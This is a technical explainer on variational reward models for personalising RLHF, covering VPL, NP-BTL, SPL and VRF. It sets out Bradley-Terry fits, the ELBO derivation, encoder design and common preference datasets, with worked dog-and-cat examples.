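# Inferring a user's preference type from a few comparisons with variational reward models

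## Learning from comparisons when people disagree

A reward model is a neural network that takes an item, such as a chatbot's answer to a prompt, and outputs a number estimating how much people would like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model to their choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Normally, developers pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model for the whole population.

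Variational reward models take a handful of comparisons by one person, infer a hidden vector that represents that person's preferences, and predict rewards that depend on the vector. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known one, Variational Preference Learning (VPL). In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) introduced a closely related model, the neural-process Bradley-Terry-Luce model (NP-BTL), which in its simplest form produces one vector per user instead of a distribution over vectors. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) proposed a successor, SPL, to repair a failure they had found in VPL. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic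 Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) proposed another successor, VRF, which combines the hidden vector with a small set of reward functions that all users share.

### One reward for everybody

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, also called Bradley-Terry-Luce or BTL. It gives the chance that a person picks item A over item B as

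P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Fitting is by maximum likelihood: each recorded choice adds −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) to the loss, and gradient descent adjusts the network to bring the total down.

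This model accounts for noise, such as when someone with a mild preference for A sometimes picks B, but not for two people who reliably pick opposite things. When their choices are pooled, the loss treats their disagreement as if it were noise.

In a simple example from Lee and colleagues, one user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one. As an illustration, suppose there is a group of each kind and each person picks their own style 90% of the time. A reward model for the formal group alone would have a gap of +2.2, and one for the casual group alone would have a gap of −2.2. If the groups are equally large, formal answers win half of the pooled comparisons and the best-fitting gap is zero. The shared model then gives both styles the same reward, although everyone in the population prefers one of them. If 70% of people belong to the formal group, formal answers win 0.7 ×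 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of comparisons. The gap is now positive, and a chatbot trained to maximise this reward will write formally for everyone, including the 30% who prefer casual answers.

Poddar and colleagues produced both outcomes in simulation. In a maze where each annotator wanted a robot to reach one of two goals, the shared reward averaged the two, and the robot trained on it went to the wrong place. In a household task, five simulated users ranked the places where a robot might put a bowl. Most ranked the desk first, and the shared model favoured the desk for all five.

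*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines how "hidden context" affects the shared reward. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The paper proves that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their Borda count, which is the average chance that an item beats the other items in the set. Borda count does not measure how much is at stake for each person. The paper's example is an assistant for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of value from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20 units (the stakes are invented for illustration). The average gain is 3.2 units, but the grant information loses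 80% of its comparisons, so the shared reward ranks it below the alternative.

Changing the loss function would not fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method that sees only anonymous comparisons can recover average utility in every case, even with unlimited data. But if the disagreement behaves like independent noise with the same distribution for every item, the shared reward ranks items by average utility. Pooling is therefore harmless for some kinds of disagreement, but it becomes a problem when the same people keep disagreeing about the same things.

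*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a game to illustrate the value of knowing who the user is. A player picks one of two answers, a user then appears at random, and the player earns a reward according to that user's preference. If the player instead sees the user before picking, the expected reward cannot fall, and it stays the same if all users agree. For the formal and casual groups above, with a reward of 1 whenever the user would have made the same pick, the expected reward rises from 0.50 to 0.90 when the groups are equal in size and from 0.66 to 0.90 when the split is 70 to 30.

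### The missing variable

The remedy is to give the reward model the input it lacked. Let z, the latent, be an unobserved vector that stands for one user's preferences, and let the reward depend on it:

P(A ≻ B given z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Two users with different values of z can now have opposite rewards for the same item without contradiction. Nobody has to specify in advance what z means. It might come to represent a taste for short answers, a cultural background, or something with no name. Poddar and colleagues point out that, beyond ordinary RLHF data, the method needs only a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

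Siththaranjan and colleagues had tried something simpler, distributional preference learning (DPL). A DPL model has no user input. It returns a distribution of rewards for each item in place of a single number, and the width of the distribution represents how much the item's value varies with the hidden context. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s for each item. Its loss for a choice of A over B is

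−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a row of evenly spaced reward values.

DPL is good at detecting disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on chatbot comparisons that annotators had made under two instructions, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They measured r², the share of the variation in reward that the items account for. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 on the two combined, although the model was not given the instruction for each pair. Scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution also penalises answers that people judge very differently. With the other version of DPL, this cut the share of jailbreak prompts on which the model scored the harmful answer higher from 32% to 13%.

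DPL cannot identify which user has which reward. In a population split evenly between dog people and cat people, a DPL model would give a text about dogs and a text about cats the same average reward and the same wide spread. It would predict a 50% chance that any user prefers the dog text, however many choices that user has already made, because it does not take those choices as input. The loss also treats the rewards of the two texts as independent draws, so the model cannot capture the most useful fact about this population, that people who rate dogs highly rate cats low.

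Kobalczyk and colleagues show the difference on a toy problem. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. Above 0.5, half the users prefer larger numbers and half prefer smaller ones. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gave a flat reward in that region. DPL correctly showed a wide spread of rewards there but could not adapt to either kind of user. NP-BTL, given ten choices by one user, recovered the shape of that user's reward.

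### Two kinds of user, worked exactly

When the preference types are few and known, ordinary probability theory is enough to infer z. For example, z has two possible values if everyone is either a dog person or a cat person. Suppose again that the two types are equally common and that each person picks a text about their own animal 90% of the time.

Before a new user has chosen anything, the probability that they are a dog person is 0.50. This is the prior: the distribution over the latent before anyone has seen the user's comparisons. The user then picks a dog text over a cat text. A dog person does this with probability 0.9 and a cat person with probability 0.1, so Bayes' rule gives

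(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

as the new probability of a dog person. This is the posterior, the distribution over the latent after the comparisons. A second dog choice moves it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988. To predict the next choice, weight each type's behaviour by its posterior probability. After two dog choices the chance of a third is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 0.89.

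| Choices so far | Probability of a dog person | Predicted chance that the next choice is a dog |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| dog | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| dog, dog | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| dog, dog, dog | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| dog, cat | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The prediction levels off at 0.90, however much data the model has about the user, because even a user known to be a dog person picks a cat text one time in ten. That figure is plausible for real people. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, reason from survey research that a person's consistency with their own earlier preferences probably does not exceed 0.9. In the last row of the table, one choice of each kind cancels out and leaves the model's prediction where it started. In their first two comparisons, 18% of users will give such a split answer.

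The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far the posterior is from the prior. For a posterior q and a prior p over the types, it is the sum over types of q × log(q / p), and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the example, using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.37 after one dog choice and 0.63 after two. Complete certainty would give log 2, or 0.69. For a continuous latent, an integral replaces the sum. Variational training, discussed later, penalises this divergence.

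### Why the exact method breaks down

The example was easy for two reasons. The behaviour of each type was known in advance, and the bottom of the fraction in Bayes' rule was a sum of two terms. A variational reward model has neither advantage. Its latent is a vector of real numbers, and the rewards come from a neural network that is itself still learning. For a context C, meaning the few labelled comparisons available from one user, Bayes' rule becomes

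p(z given C) = p(C given z) p(z) / ∫ p(C given z′) p(z′) dz′

where p(C given z) is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the choices in C. The integral runs over every possible latent, and with a neural network inside it there is no formula for the answer. Adding it up on a grid is hopeless. Poddar and colleagues used latents of 512 and 1,024 dimensions for their language models, and ten grid points per dimension would mean at least 10^512 evaluations. Random draws of z can approximate the integral, but every draw costs a pass through the reward model for each item in the context, and training would need new draws for each user at each step because the network keeps changing.

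The solution is to train a second network, the encoder, that maps a context directly to an approximate posterior. This approach, called amortised inference, does most of the computation once, during training on many users. In the training loop that Kobalczyk and colleagues describe, each step draws a user at random, splits that user's comparisons into a context and targets (the comparisons to predict), predicts the targets from the context, and updates the networks. Inferring a new user's approximate posterior then takes one pass through the encoder.

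The alternative is to fit each user separately, in the purest form by training a reward model for each person on that person's comparisons alone. Dong and colleagues note that this would in theory give the best personalisation if each user supplied enough data. Most users do not. In one of the test sets below, a new user comes with about ten comparisons, far too few to fine-tune a language model. Another form needs less data from each user because it keeps a set of shared reward functions fixed and fits only a short list of weights per user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses this method and re-estimates the user's weights from all the answers so far each time a new answer arrives.

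Lee and colleagues cite as an advantage of VRF that it needs no such optimisation for a new user. The time saved seems a weak argument, since fitting a dozen numbers is quick. Their statistical argument is better, because an encoder trained on a thousand people can learn what usually goes along with a given choice, whereas fitting one user in isolation uses only that user's few choices. But for a user unlike anyone in the training data, the encoder may return a poor posterior, and a single pass can't correct it.

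### The recurring test sets

Most experiments on these models use one of five sets of comparisons. In three of them the users are simulated.

- Pets has a single prompt, which asks for a text about a pet, and answers about birds, dogs, cats or rabbits. Both of its user types like birds best and rabbits least, and they disagree only about dogs and cats.
- UF-P comes from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers that GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Each simulated user cares about one attribute and always picks the answer with the higher score on it; UF-P-2 has helpfulness and honesty users, and UF-P-4 has a type for each of the four attributes.
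- PersonalLLM, by Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, has 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight good answers each, scored by ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a random weighting of those ten models, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim that such users closely resemble people.
- PRISM consists of real conversations between crdowdworkers and chatbots, in which the participants scored several answers at each turn. Lee and colleagues turn the best-scored and worst-scored answers into pairs, and use 623 people for training and another 623 as new users.
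- TL;DR contains comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts by paid annotators. There are many comparisons per person but few people: Lee and colleagues keep 40 annotators, and Dong and colleagues only the five most active.

The name UF-P covers more than one version of the dataset. Poddar and colleagues removed from UF-P-2 every pair on which the two types agree, which left about 4,000 pairs per type. From UF-P-4 they removed only the pairs on which all four types agree, so two given types still agree on some of the remaining pairs. Kim and Kim list 55,636 training samples for UF-P-2, and their version appears to keep pairs on which the types agree. Their shared reward model predicts about 62% of choices correctly, which should not be possible if the two types were equally common and disagreed on every pair. Results on "UF-P-2" from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

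The datasets also differ in how much personalisation could help. Dong and colleagues measured how often each user agrees with the majority vote. In PersonalLLM, where they treated eight of the underlying reward models as users, agreement ranged from 33% to 93%, so reversing the majority vote would predict at least one user's choices better than following it. Among the five TL;DR annotators, agreement ranged only from 81% to 87%. At least one of the five dissented on 49% of the pairs, but the dissent was spread fairly evenly among them, and Dong and colleagues conclude that TL;DR has limited potential for personalisation.

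## The training objective

Training fits the encoder and the reward model together. The data contain only comparisons, not any user's true z, so the natural goal is to make each user's recorded choices as probable as possible. Computing that probability requires the same kind of integral that ruled out the exact method. Variational training therefore maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which a computer can estimate and which never exceeds the logarithm of that probability.

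### From an integral to a bound

Take one user with N comparisons, and call the whole set D. In comparison i the user chose item Aᵢ over item Bᵢ, and gᵢ(z) = r(Aᵢ, z) − r(Bᵢ, z) is the reward gap between them. For a given z, the probability of all N choices is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities σ(gᵢ(z)). Averaging over the prior p(z) gives

log p(D) = log ∫ p(z) ∏ᵢ σ(gᵢ(z)) dz

The product stands inside the integral because a single z governs all of the user's choices.

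Now let q(z) be the encoder's distribution for this user. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) changes nothing, but it turns the integral into an average over latents drawn from the encoder. With E_q for that average,

log p(D) = log E_q[ p(z) ∏ᵢ σ(gᵢ(z)) / q(z) ]

Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 0.9 and 0.1, the log of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logs is −1.20. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound, and it also turns the product into a sum:

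log p(D) ≥ Σᵢ E_q[log σ(gᵢ(z))] − KL(q ‖ p)

The right-hand side is the ELBO. The likelihood term is high when the reward model predicts the user's choices well using latents drawn from the encoder. The KL term penalizes differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior.

The bound falls short of log p(D) by exactly KL(q ‖ p(z given D)), the divergence of the encoder's distribution from the true posterior. For a fixed reward model, raising the bound pulls the encoder towards the answer that Bayes' rule would give. The dog-and-cat population makes this easy to check. Suppose a user has made one choice, for a dog text, and the encoder returns some probability that this is a dog person:

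| Encoder's probability of a dog person | Likelihood term | KL term | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.204 | 0.000 | −1.204 |
| 0.90 | −0.325 | 0.368 | −0.693 |
| 0.99 | −0.127 | 0.637 | −0.764 |

The bound is highest at 0.90, the exact posterior, where it equals the true log-likelihood of log 0.5. It is lower at 0.99 because the extra confidence increases the KL term more than the likelihood term.

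### How many comparisons share a KL term

The derivation above has one KL term for all of a user's comparisons. Poddar and colleagues instead start from the log-likelihood of a single comparison, with its own integral over z. Their encoder still reads several comparisons by the same user, but each comparison being predicted has its own full KL term. Kim and Kim write the bound per user, but they average the log-likelihoods of the user's comparisons instead of summing them, so the KL term has the same relative weight as in Poddar and colleagues' objective.

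Both forms are valid lower bounds, but they can favour different models. In the pet population, suppose the context is long enough to reveal a user's type with certainty. Identifying the type adds a KL term of log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), but reduces the average loss per target from 0.69, the loss of a 50% guess, to 0.33. With one target per KL term, a model that identifies the user has a total loss of 1.02, compared with 0.69 for a model that ignores the latent, so training favours ignoring the user. With two targets, the totals are 1.34 and 1.39, so training slightly favours identifying the user. With 20 targets, the totals are 7.2 and 13.9.

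The KL weight β, which multiplies the KL term, can correct this imbalance. For a user with 20 targets, dividing the full bound by 20 gives the KL term a weight of 1/20, so setting β = 0.05 in VPL's form restores the balance. A weight below 1 can therefore be consistent with Bayes' rule. But the language-model experiments with VPL and SPL use weights of 0.0001 or less, which would match the full bound only for users with at least 10,000 comparisons each.

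### VPL's training loop

To train the encoder and the reward model, Poddar and colleagues repeat these steps, in batches:

1. Sample a user, a context of labelled comparisons by that user, and a target.
2. Pass the context through the encoder, which returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each dimension of the latent.
3. Draw noise ε from a standard normal distribution and set z = μ + s × ε.
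4. Attach this z to both items of the target and score each with the reward model.
5. Compute the cross-entropy, −log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)).
6. Compute the KL term, multiply it by β and add it to the cross-entropy.
7. Update both networks by gradient descent on the total.

Step 3 is the reparameterisation trick. Gradient descent requires computing how the loss would change if μ or s changed slightly, and a bare random draw gives no such derivative. Writing the draw as z = μ + s × ε confines the randomness to ε, which does not depend on the networks. Raising μ by 0.01 then raises z by 0.01, and raising s by 0.01 changes z by 0.01 × ε. One draw per target gives an estimate of the likelihood term that is noisy but right on average, and the noise averages out over many steps.

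On the larger language datasets, Poddar and colleagues found that they had to pair each target with several contexts to get an effective encoder. They copied each target four or eight times and gave each copy a different context, drawn from a pool of the user's comparisons. The pool held 100 comparisons for GPT-2, the smaller model, and 16 for Llama 2. Varying the context favours an encoder that extracts the same preference from different sets of comparisons. The copying does not change the relative weight of the likelihood and KL terms, because each copy adds one of each.

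### One step in one dimension

Suppose the latent has one dimension, the prior is a standard normal, and the encoder reads a context and returns μ = 0.8 and s = 0.5. The KL divergence has a closed form:

KL = ½ (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²) = ½ (0.64 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.638 nats

For a latent with many dimensions, the KL term is the sum of this expression over all of them.

A noise draw of ε = 0.4 gives z = 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen item 1.2 above the rejected one at this z. The predicted chance of the user's actual choice is σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77, and the cross-entropy is −log σ(1.2) ≈ 0.263. The total loss is 0.901 with β = 1 and 0.327 with β = 0.1.

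The two parts of the loss push the encoder's mean in opposite directions. Assume that the reward gap for this pair is 1.2 × z. A small increase in μ would then lower the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.28 per unit and raise the KL term at a rate of 0.80. With β = 1, the KL term has the larger effect, so the update moves the mean back towards zero, although a larger mean would predict this user's choice better. With β = 0.1, the cross-entropy has the larger effect and the mean grows. The two effects cancel at β ≈ 0.35. If three such targets shared one KL term, the mean would grow even with β = 1, because the cross-entropy would fall at a rate of 0.83 while the KL term rose at 0.80.

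In this step, both loss terms push the standard deviation s up. The KL term does so because the current value, 0.5, is narrower than the prior. The cross-entropy does so because the noise was positive, so a larger s would have moved z further in the helpful direction. If the noise draw had been −0.4, the cross-entropy would have pushed s down. It also pushes s down on average over many draws, because a draw in the wrong direction raises the loss more than an equally large draw in the right direction lowers it. The same step also updates the reward model, increasing the reward gap it assigns to this pair at z = 1.0.

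### A learned prior

The prior is standard normal only by convention. For VPL's control tasks, the maze and robot simulations, Poddar and colleagues instead learned the prior's mean and standard deviation for each latent dimension, using the same objective as for the networks. They report that this improved performance and made training more stable.

A two-user example shows how this changes the KL term. Suppose the encoder places one user at +2 and another at −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Against a standard normal prior, the KL term is 2.32 nats for each user. The normal prior that minimises the average KL term has mean 0 and variance 4.25, which is the users' average squared distance from 0 (4) plus the encoder's variance (0.25). Against this wider prior, the KL term falls to 1.42 nats for each user.

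The networks could in principle have reduced the KL term by the same amount without a learned prior. Dividing all latents by 2.06, the standard deviation of the wider prior, lowers the KL term against a standard normal to the same 1.42, and the reward model can multiply its input by 2.06 to compensate. A learned normal prior therefore does not expand the set of models the networks can represent. It probably helps by making optimisation easier, which would fit the reported gain in stability.

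Lee and colleagues go further with VRF, which uses an equal mixture of several normal distributions as its prior, one for each shared reward function. In the example above, a mixture with one component on each user would reduce the KL term to about 0.69 (log 2), the information needed to identify one of two types. Rescaling a single normal distribution cannot achieve this. With a mixture prior, however, the KL term has no closed form, so Lee and colleagues estimate it from random draws.

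A flexible prior can also overfit. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) studies this problem for priors over a neural network's weights, learned from multiple datasets. Learned priors almost always predicted better than standard ones. But on two problems, one with two training datasets and the other with ten, the best model kept part of its prior fixed. In preference learning, each user corresponds to a dataset, so the risk of overfitting should be greatest for collections with few annotators, such as TL;DR.

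### Contexts, targets and the neural-process objective

The derivation of the ELBO does not specify which comparisons the encoder should take as input. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs its own input, but a reward model in use must predict new comparisons from a few old ones. Splitting each user's data into a context for the encoder and targets to predict makes training resemble this use.

The idea comes from Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*. A neural process is a model that learns from many related functions, then predicts a new function from a few observed points. For preferences, the function is one user's reward and the points are comparisons. In the version with a latent distribution, the objective for context C and targets T is

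Σ over targets of E_q[log p(target given z)] − KL( q(z given C and T) ‖ q(z given C) )

During training, z is drawn from the encoder's distribution given the context and targets together, and the KL term compares that distribution with the encoder's output for the context alone. This objective, from Garnelo and colleagues, penalizes only the information that the targets add to the context, whereas VPL's KL term penalizes everything the encoder infers about a user. If a pet user has picked two dog texts and the target is a third dog choice, the exact posterior after all three is 0.68 nats from the prior but only 0.008 nats from the posterior after the first two. The model is therefore under much less pressure to discard information from the context than it would be with VPL's objective.

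The objective above uses q(z given C) where the exact formula has p(z given C), the true posterior after the context. Garnelo and colleagues make this substitution because the true posterior is intractable. As *Dimension Agnostic Neural Processes* (2025) points out, the result is no longer an exact lower bound on the log-probability of the targets given the context.

NP-BTL is simpler still. In the version that Kobalczyk and colleagues present, the encoder h averages over the pairs in the context and returns one vector, z = h(C). The loss for one user is

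L = −Σ over targets of log σ(r(chosen, h(C)) − r(rejected, h(C)))

The model is trained without sampling, a prior or a KL term. *Sparse Gaussian Neural Processes* (2025) describes this kind of model as a latent neural process whose posterior has shrunk to a single point.

The models also divide up the comparisons in different ways:

| Model | Encoder returns | Targets in training | KL term measured from |
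|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | normal distribution | one comparison per context | fixed or learned normal prior |
| VRF | normal distribution | comparisons outside the context | learned mixture of normals |
| Latent neural process | normal distribution | new points, usually with the context points included | encoder's output for the context alone |
| NP-BTL | single vector | 20 comparisons, with the context among them | no KL term |

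Kobalczyk and colleagues train NP-BTL with a context of 0 to 10 comparisons and include those comparisons among the 20 targets. On average, a quarter of the loss is therefore computed on comparisons whose answers the encoder has already seen. This may favour an encoder that memorises answers over one that generalises, but it cannot inflate the reported accuracy, because at test time they score only comparisons outside the context.

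NP-BTL trains on contexts of varying size, including empty ones, so it learns what to predict for a user who has not answered anything. Poddar and colleagues also varied the context size for VPL, using one to four pairs for Pets and two to eight for UF-P-4, so Kobalczyk and colleagues are only partly right to describe VPL as tied to a fixed number of context pairs. However, VPL does not train on empty contexts. For a user without comparisons, it has to draw z from the prior, which is meaningful only if the KL term has kept the encoder's outputs close to the prior.

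### What a single vector gives up

Training is easier with a single value for the latent instead of a distribution. The loss can be computed exactly for each batch, and there is no KL penalty, so there is no β to tune and no pressure on the latent to carry less information about the user. The model also trains directly on the probability of a user's new choices given their old ones, which is what it has to predict in use.

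Even with a single vector, NP-BTL can in principle express the right amount of uncertainty when it predicts one comparison at a time. After one dog choice, the encoder can produce a vector at which the reward model gives another dog choice the correct probability, 0.82. It can map longer contexts to vectors that give 0.89 or 0.90.

A model with one fixed vector cannot represent the correlation between a user's answers. Before a pet user has chosen anything, the chance of a dog choice is 50%, and the chance that the first two choices are both dogs is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41%. The fixed-vector model treats the two choices as independent and gives 25%. Garnelo and colleagues describe the same limitation in models without a latent distribution, which cannot draw several functions that all fit one context. Similarly, a reward model without a distribution cannot produce both a dog person and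 a cat person as possible explanations of the same answers. Poddar and colleagues use the encoder's distribution to choose which comparisons to show a new user, and the single-vector version has no direct substitute for this.

VPL has this advantage only if the width of its distribution reflects real uncertainty about the user. Without a KL term, the likelihood term is highest when q puts all its weight on the single best z, so training drives the standard deviation towards zero. Poddar and colleagues set β, the weight on the KL term, to zero for UF-P. In those runs VPL has essentially NP-BTL's objective with noise added to the latent, and the objective doesn't tie the distribution's width to that uncertainty.

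Another option is to keep the distribution and train the averaged prediction directly. The objective becomes log E_q[p(T given z)], with z drawn from q(z given C), so the average comes before the logarithm. *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes* (2020) shows that the objective of Garnelo and colleagues equals this one minus a further KL divergence. That divergence is zero only if the encoder's output for context and targets together is what Bayes' rule would give from its output for the context alone. *Amortised Inference in Neural Networks for Small-Scale Probabilistic Meta-Learning* (2023) argues that the variational objective may waste modelling power on meeting this condition, at the expense of good predictions. However, *Dimension Agnostic Neural Processes* notes that the direct objective tends to have higher variance, and variational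 training generally generalised better in its experiments. Neither result comes from preference data, so it remains unclear which objective is better for reward models.

VRF comes close to the direct objective for single comparisons. Each user has a set of weights on the shared reward functions, and each function gives its own reward gap for a pair. Lee and colleagues take the weighted mean m and weighted variance v of these gaps, treat the user's gap as normally distributed, and use an approximation due to the physicist David MacKay for the average predicted probability:

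E[σ(gap)] ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

When the functions with the most weight for a user disagree about a pair, v is large, the prediction moves towards 50%, and the pair has less influence on training. When one function has all the weight, v is zero and the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

### Predicting for a new user

For a new user, Bayesian prediction averages over the latent z. It draws many values of z from the encoder's distribution, computes σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)) for each, and takes the mean. Setting z to the posterior mean and computing a single prediction requires less computation. Poddar and colleagues draw a value of z from the encoder's distribution and condition the policy on it. This also requires little computation, but the result depends on chance.

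In the one-dimensional example, with μ = 0.8, s = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1.2 × z, the posterior mean gives a 72% chance that the user prefers the first item, and averaging over the distribution gives about 71%. A single draw can be far from both, giving 51% with noise of −1.5 and 87% with noise of +1.5. If the posterior were much wider, with s = 2, its mean would still give 72%, but the average would fall to about 63%.

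In this example, averaging changes the model's confidence but not its choice, because the gap is proportional to z and the distribution is symmetric. A real reward model is nonlinear in z, so averaging and using the posterior mean can pick different items. The posterior mean is riskiest when the context leaves two types of user possible, such as after one dog choice and one cat choice. A single normal distribution that covers both types must also cover the space between them, and its mean may not match any real user.

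Most of the papers report accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred item gets the higher reward. Accuracy is a weak test of whether the encoder's uncertainty is right. In VRF, the correction for variance divides the mean reward gap by a positive number, which cannot change which item scores higher, so any gain in accuracy from the correction must come from its effect on training. Testing the uncertainty requires a measure that depends on the predicted probabilities, such as the average cross-entropy on new users' choices.

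## How the encoder turns labelled pairs into a distribution

The encoder compresses several pairs of long texts, and the user's choice in each, into a mean and a standard deviation for every dimension of the latent. Its design determines which facts about the user it keeps and whether the standard deviation measures uncertainty about the user or something else.

### VPL's encoder, step by step

For language models, Poddar and colleagues process a context in four steps:

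1. Run a pretrained language model over a prompt followed by one response, and keep the hidden state at the last token as the embedding of that item.
2. Feed the winner's and the loser's embeddings to a small two-layer network, which returns one vector for the pair. Every pair goes through the same network.
3. Pass all the pair vectors through a self-attention layer, which lets each one draw on the others.
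4. Output a mean and a standard deviation for each latent dimension.

In a left-to-right language model, each token's state depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole response. Poddar and colleagues also tried a weighted average over all tokens and a method for converting language models into text encoders, but using the last token's state worked best. Embedding the prompt and response together matters because the same response can suit one prompt and not another.

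The embeddings are computed once and then frozen. Otherwise, the language model would have to process almost 5,000 tokens for every target, since a context of eight pairs contains 16 responses, at 300 tokens each. With Llama 2, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the encoder reduces a context of 65,536 numbers to a latent of 1,024. However, the encoder cannot recover anything that the frozen embeddings miss, such as a subtle difference in tone. In VRF, Lee and colleagues partly avoid this problem by taking the embeddings from the same language model that they are fine-tuning to compute rewards. The embeddings improve along with that model, although it is not trained through the encoder either.

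The self-attention layer replaces each pair vector hᵢ with a weighted average over the whole context:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

Here V is a learned matrix, and the weights aᵢⱼ depend on how well hᵢ and hⱼ match under two other learned matrices. For each i, the weights add up to 1. Suppose a user picked a long formal answer over a short casual one, which could reflect a taste for length or for formality. If the user also picked the shorter of two formal answers in another pair, attention lets the encoder reinterpret the first choice as evidence of a taste for formality.

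### The order of the pairs and the winner of each

The model assumes that a user's choices are independent given z, so their probabilities multiply and the exact posterior doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. A network that read eight pairs as a sequence would have to learn that all 40,320 orderings are equivalent. Applying one shared network to every pair and combining the outputs with a symmetric operation, such as a sum, guarantees that order doesn't affect the result. Self-attention fits this design because, without position markers, reordering its inputs only reorders its outputs. The independence assumption fails if a user's taste changes over time, since recent choices should then count for more. Lee and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

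The encoder needs to know which item in each pair won. If a dog person and a cat person answer the same eight questions, their contexts contain the same texts and differ only in the choices. An encoder that ignored the winners would return the same distribution for both. In a test with noisy contexts, Poddar and colleagues flipped half of the labels, and VPL's accuracy fell to that of a shared reward model, so the encoder's useful information had come from the choices and not from the texts. With real users, the texts could help too. PRISM's participants write their own prompts, and an encoder might recognise a type of user from the topics alone.

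VPL and NP-BTL indicate the winner by position, placing its embedding first. In VRF, the input for a pair with winner embedding h⁺ and loser embedding h⁻ is

[ (h⁺ + h⁻)/2 , h⁺ − h⁻ ]

Swapping the winner and loser leaves the first half unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. Either format can be computed from the other, so they contain the same information, but VRF's separates the content of the pair from the direction of the choice. Kim and Kim found a similar separation inside a working VPL encoder, where swapping the winner and loser in every pair reversed the sign of the mean and left the variance almost unchanged.

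### Why each target needs several contexts

VPL's training gives each target four or eight contexts, which probably helps by making memorisation harder. In Poddar and colleagues' version of UF-P-2, the two user types disagree on all of the roughly 4,000 pairs. Each target therefore occurs twice with opposite labels, and the model can predict the right one only from the context. If every example kept one fixed context, the networks could memorise about 8,000 contexts and their labels. The training loss would fall, but the encoder would not have learned what the contexts of one type have in common, and it would fail on new ones. Eight contexts per target raise the number to memorise to about 64,000, which should make the networks more likely to learn the common pattern.

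Drawing the contexts from a small pool makes the encoder's task easier, because it can learn how each type judges those particular comparisons without learning to recognise helpfulness or honesty in general. With Llama 2, each context held eight of the pool's 16 comparisons, so a given comparison appeared in half of the contexts. Poddar and colleagues compare the pool to a fixed set of survey questions and name the reliance on it as a limitation.

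Kobalczyk and colleagues, who draw a new context at every training step, ran a harder test by building the test contexts from pairs the model had never seen. With ten of these comparisons, NP-BTL came close to the accuracy of separate reward models trained on users who prioritize helpfulness and users who prioritize honesty. This is better evidence that an encoder can interpret unfamiliar comparisons.

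### Sums, averages and products

Bayes' rule suggests how to combine the pairs. Taking logarithms gives

log p(z given C) = log p(z) + Σᵢ log σ(gᵢ(z)) + constant

where gᵢ(z) is the reward gap between the winner and the loser of pair i. Each comparison contributes its own term, and the terms add up. In the pet population, the encoder could score each dog choice +1 and each cat choice −1. The probability of a dog person is then σ(2.2 × sum), which reproduces the exact posteriors worked out earlier.

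In its simplest form, NP-BTL averages instead of summing:

z = h₂( (1/n) Σᵢ h₁(winnerᵢ, loserᵢ) )

where h₁ and h₂ are small networks. An average loses the number of comparisons. One dog choice and three dog choices both average +1, so the model would make the same prediction for both users, although the correct chances of another dog choice are 0.82 and 0.90. NP-BTL's single vector can therefore express the right confidence only if the pooling step preserves the count. The version for language data does so, because Kobalczyk and colleagues pass the pairs through self-attention and then sum the outputs. Self-attention alone would not preserve the count. Its weights add up to 1, so three identical pairs produce the same output vectors as one.

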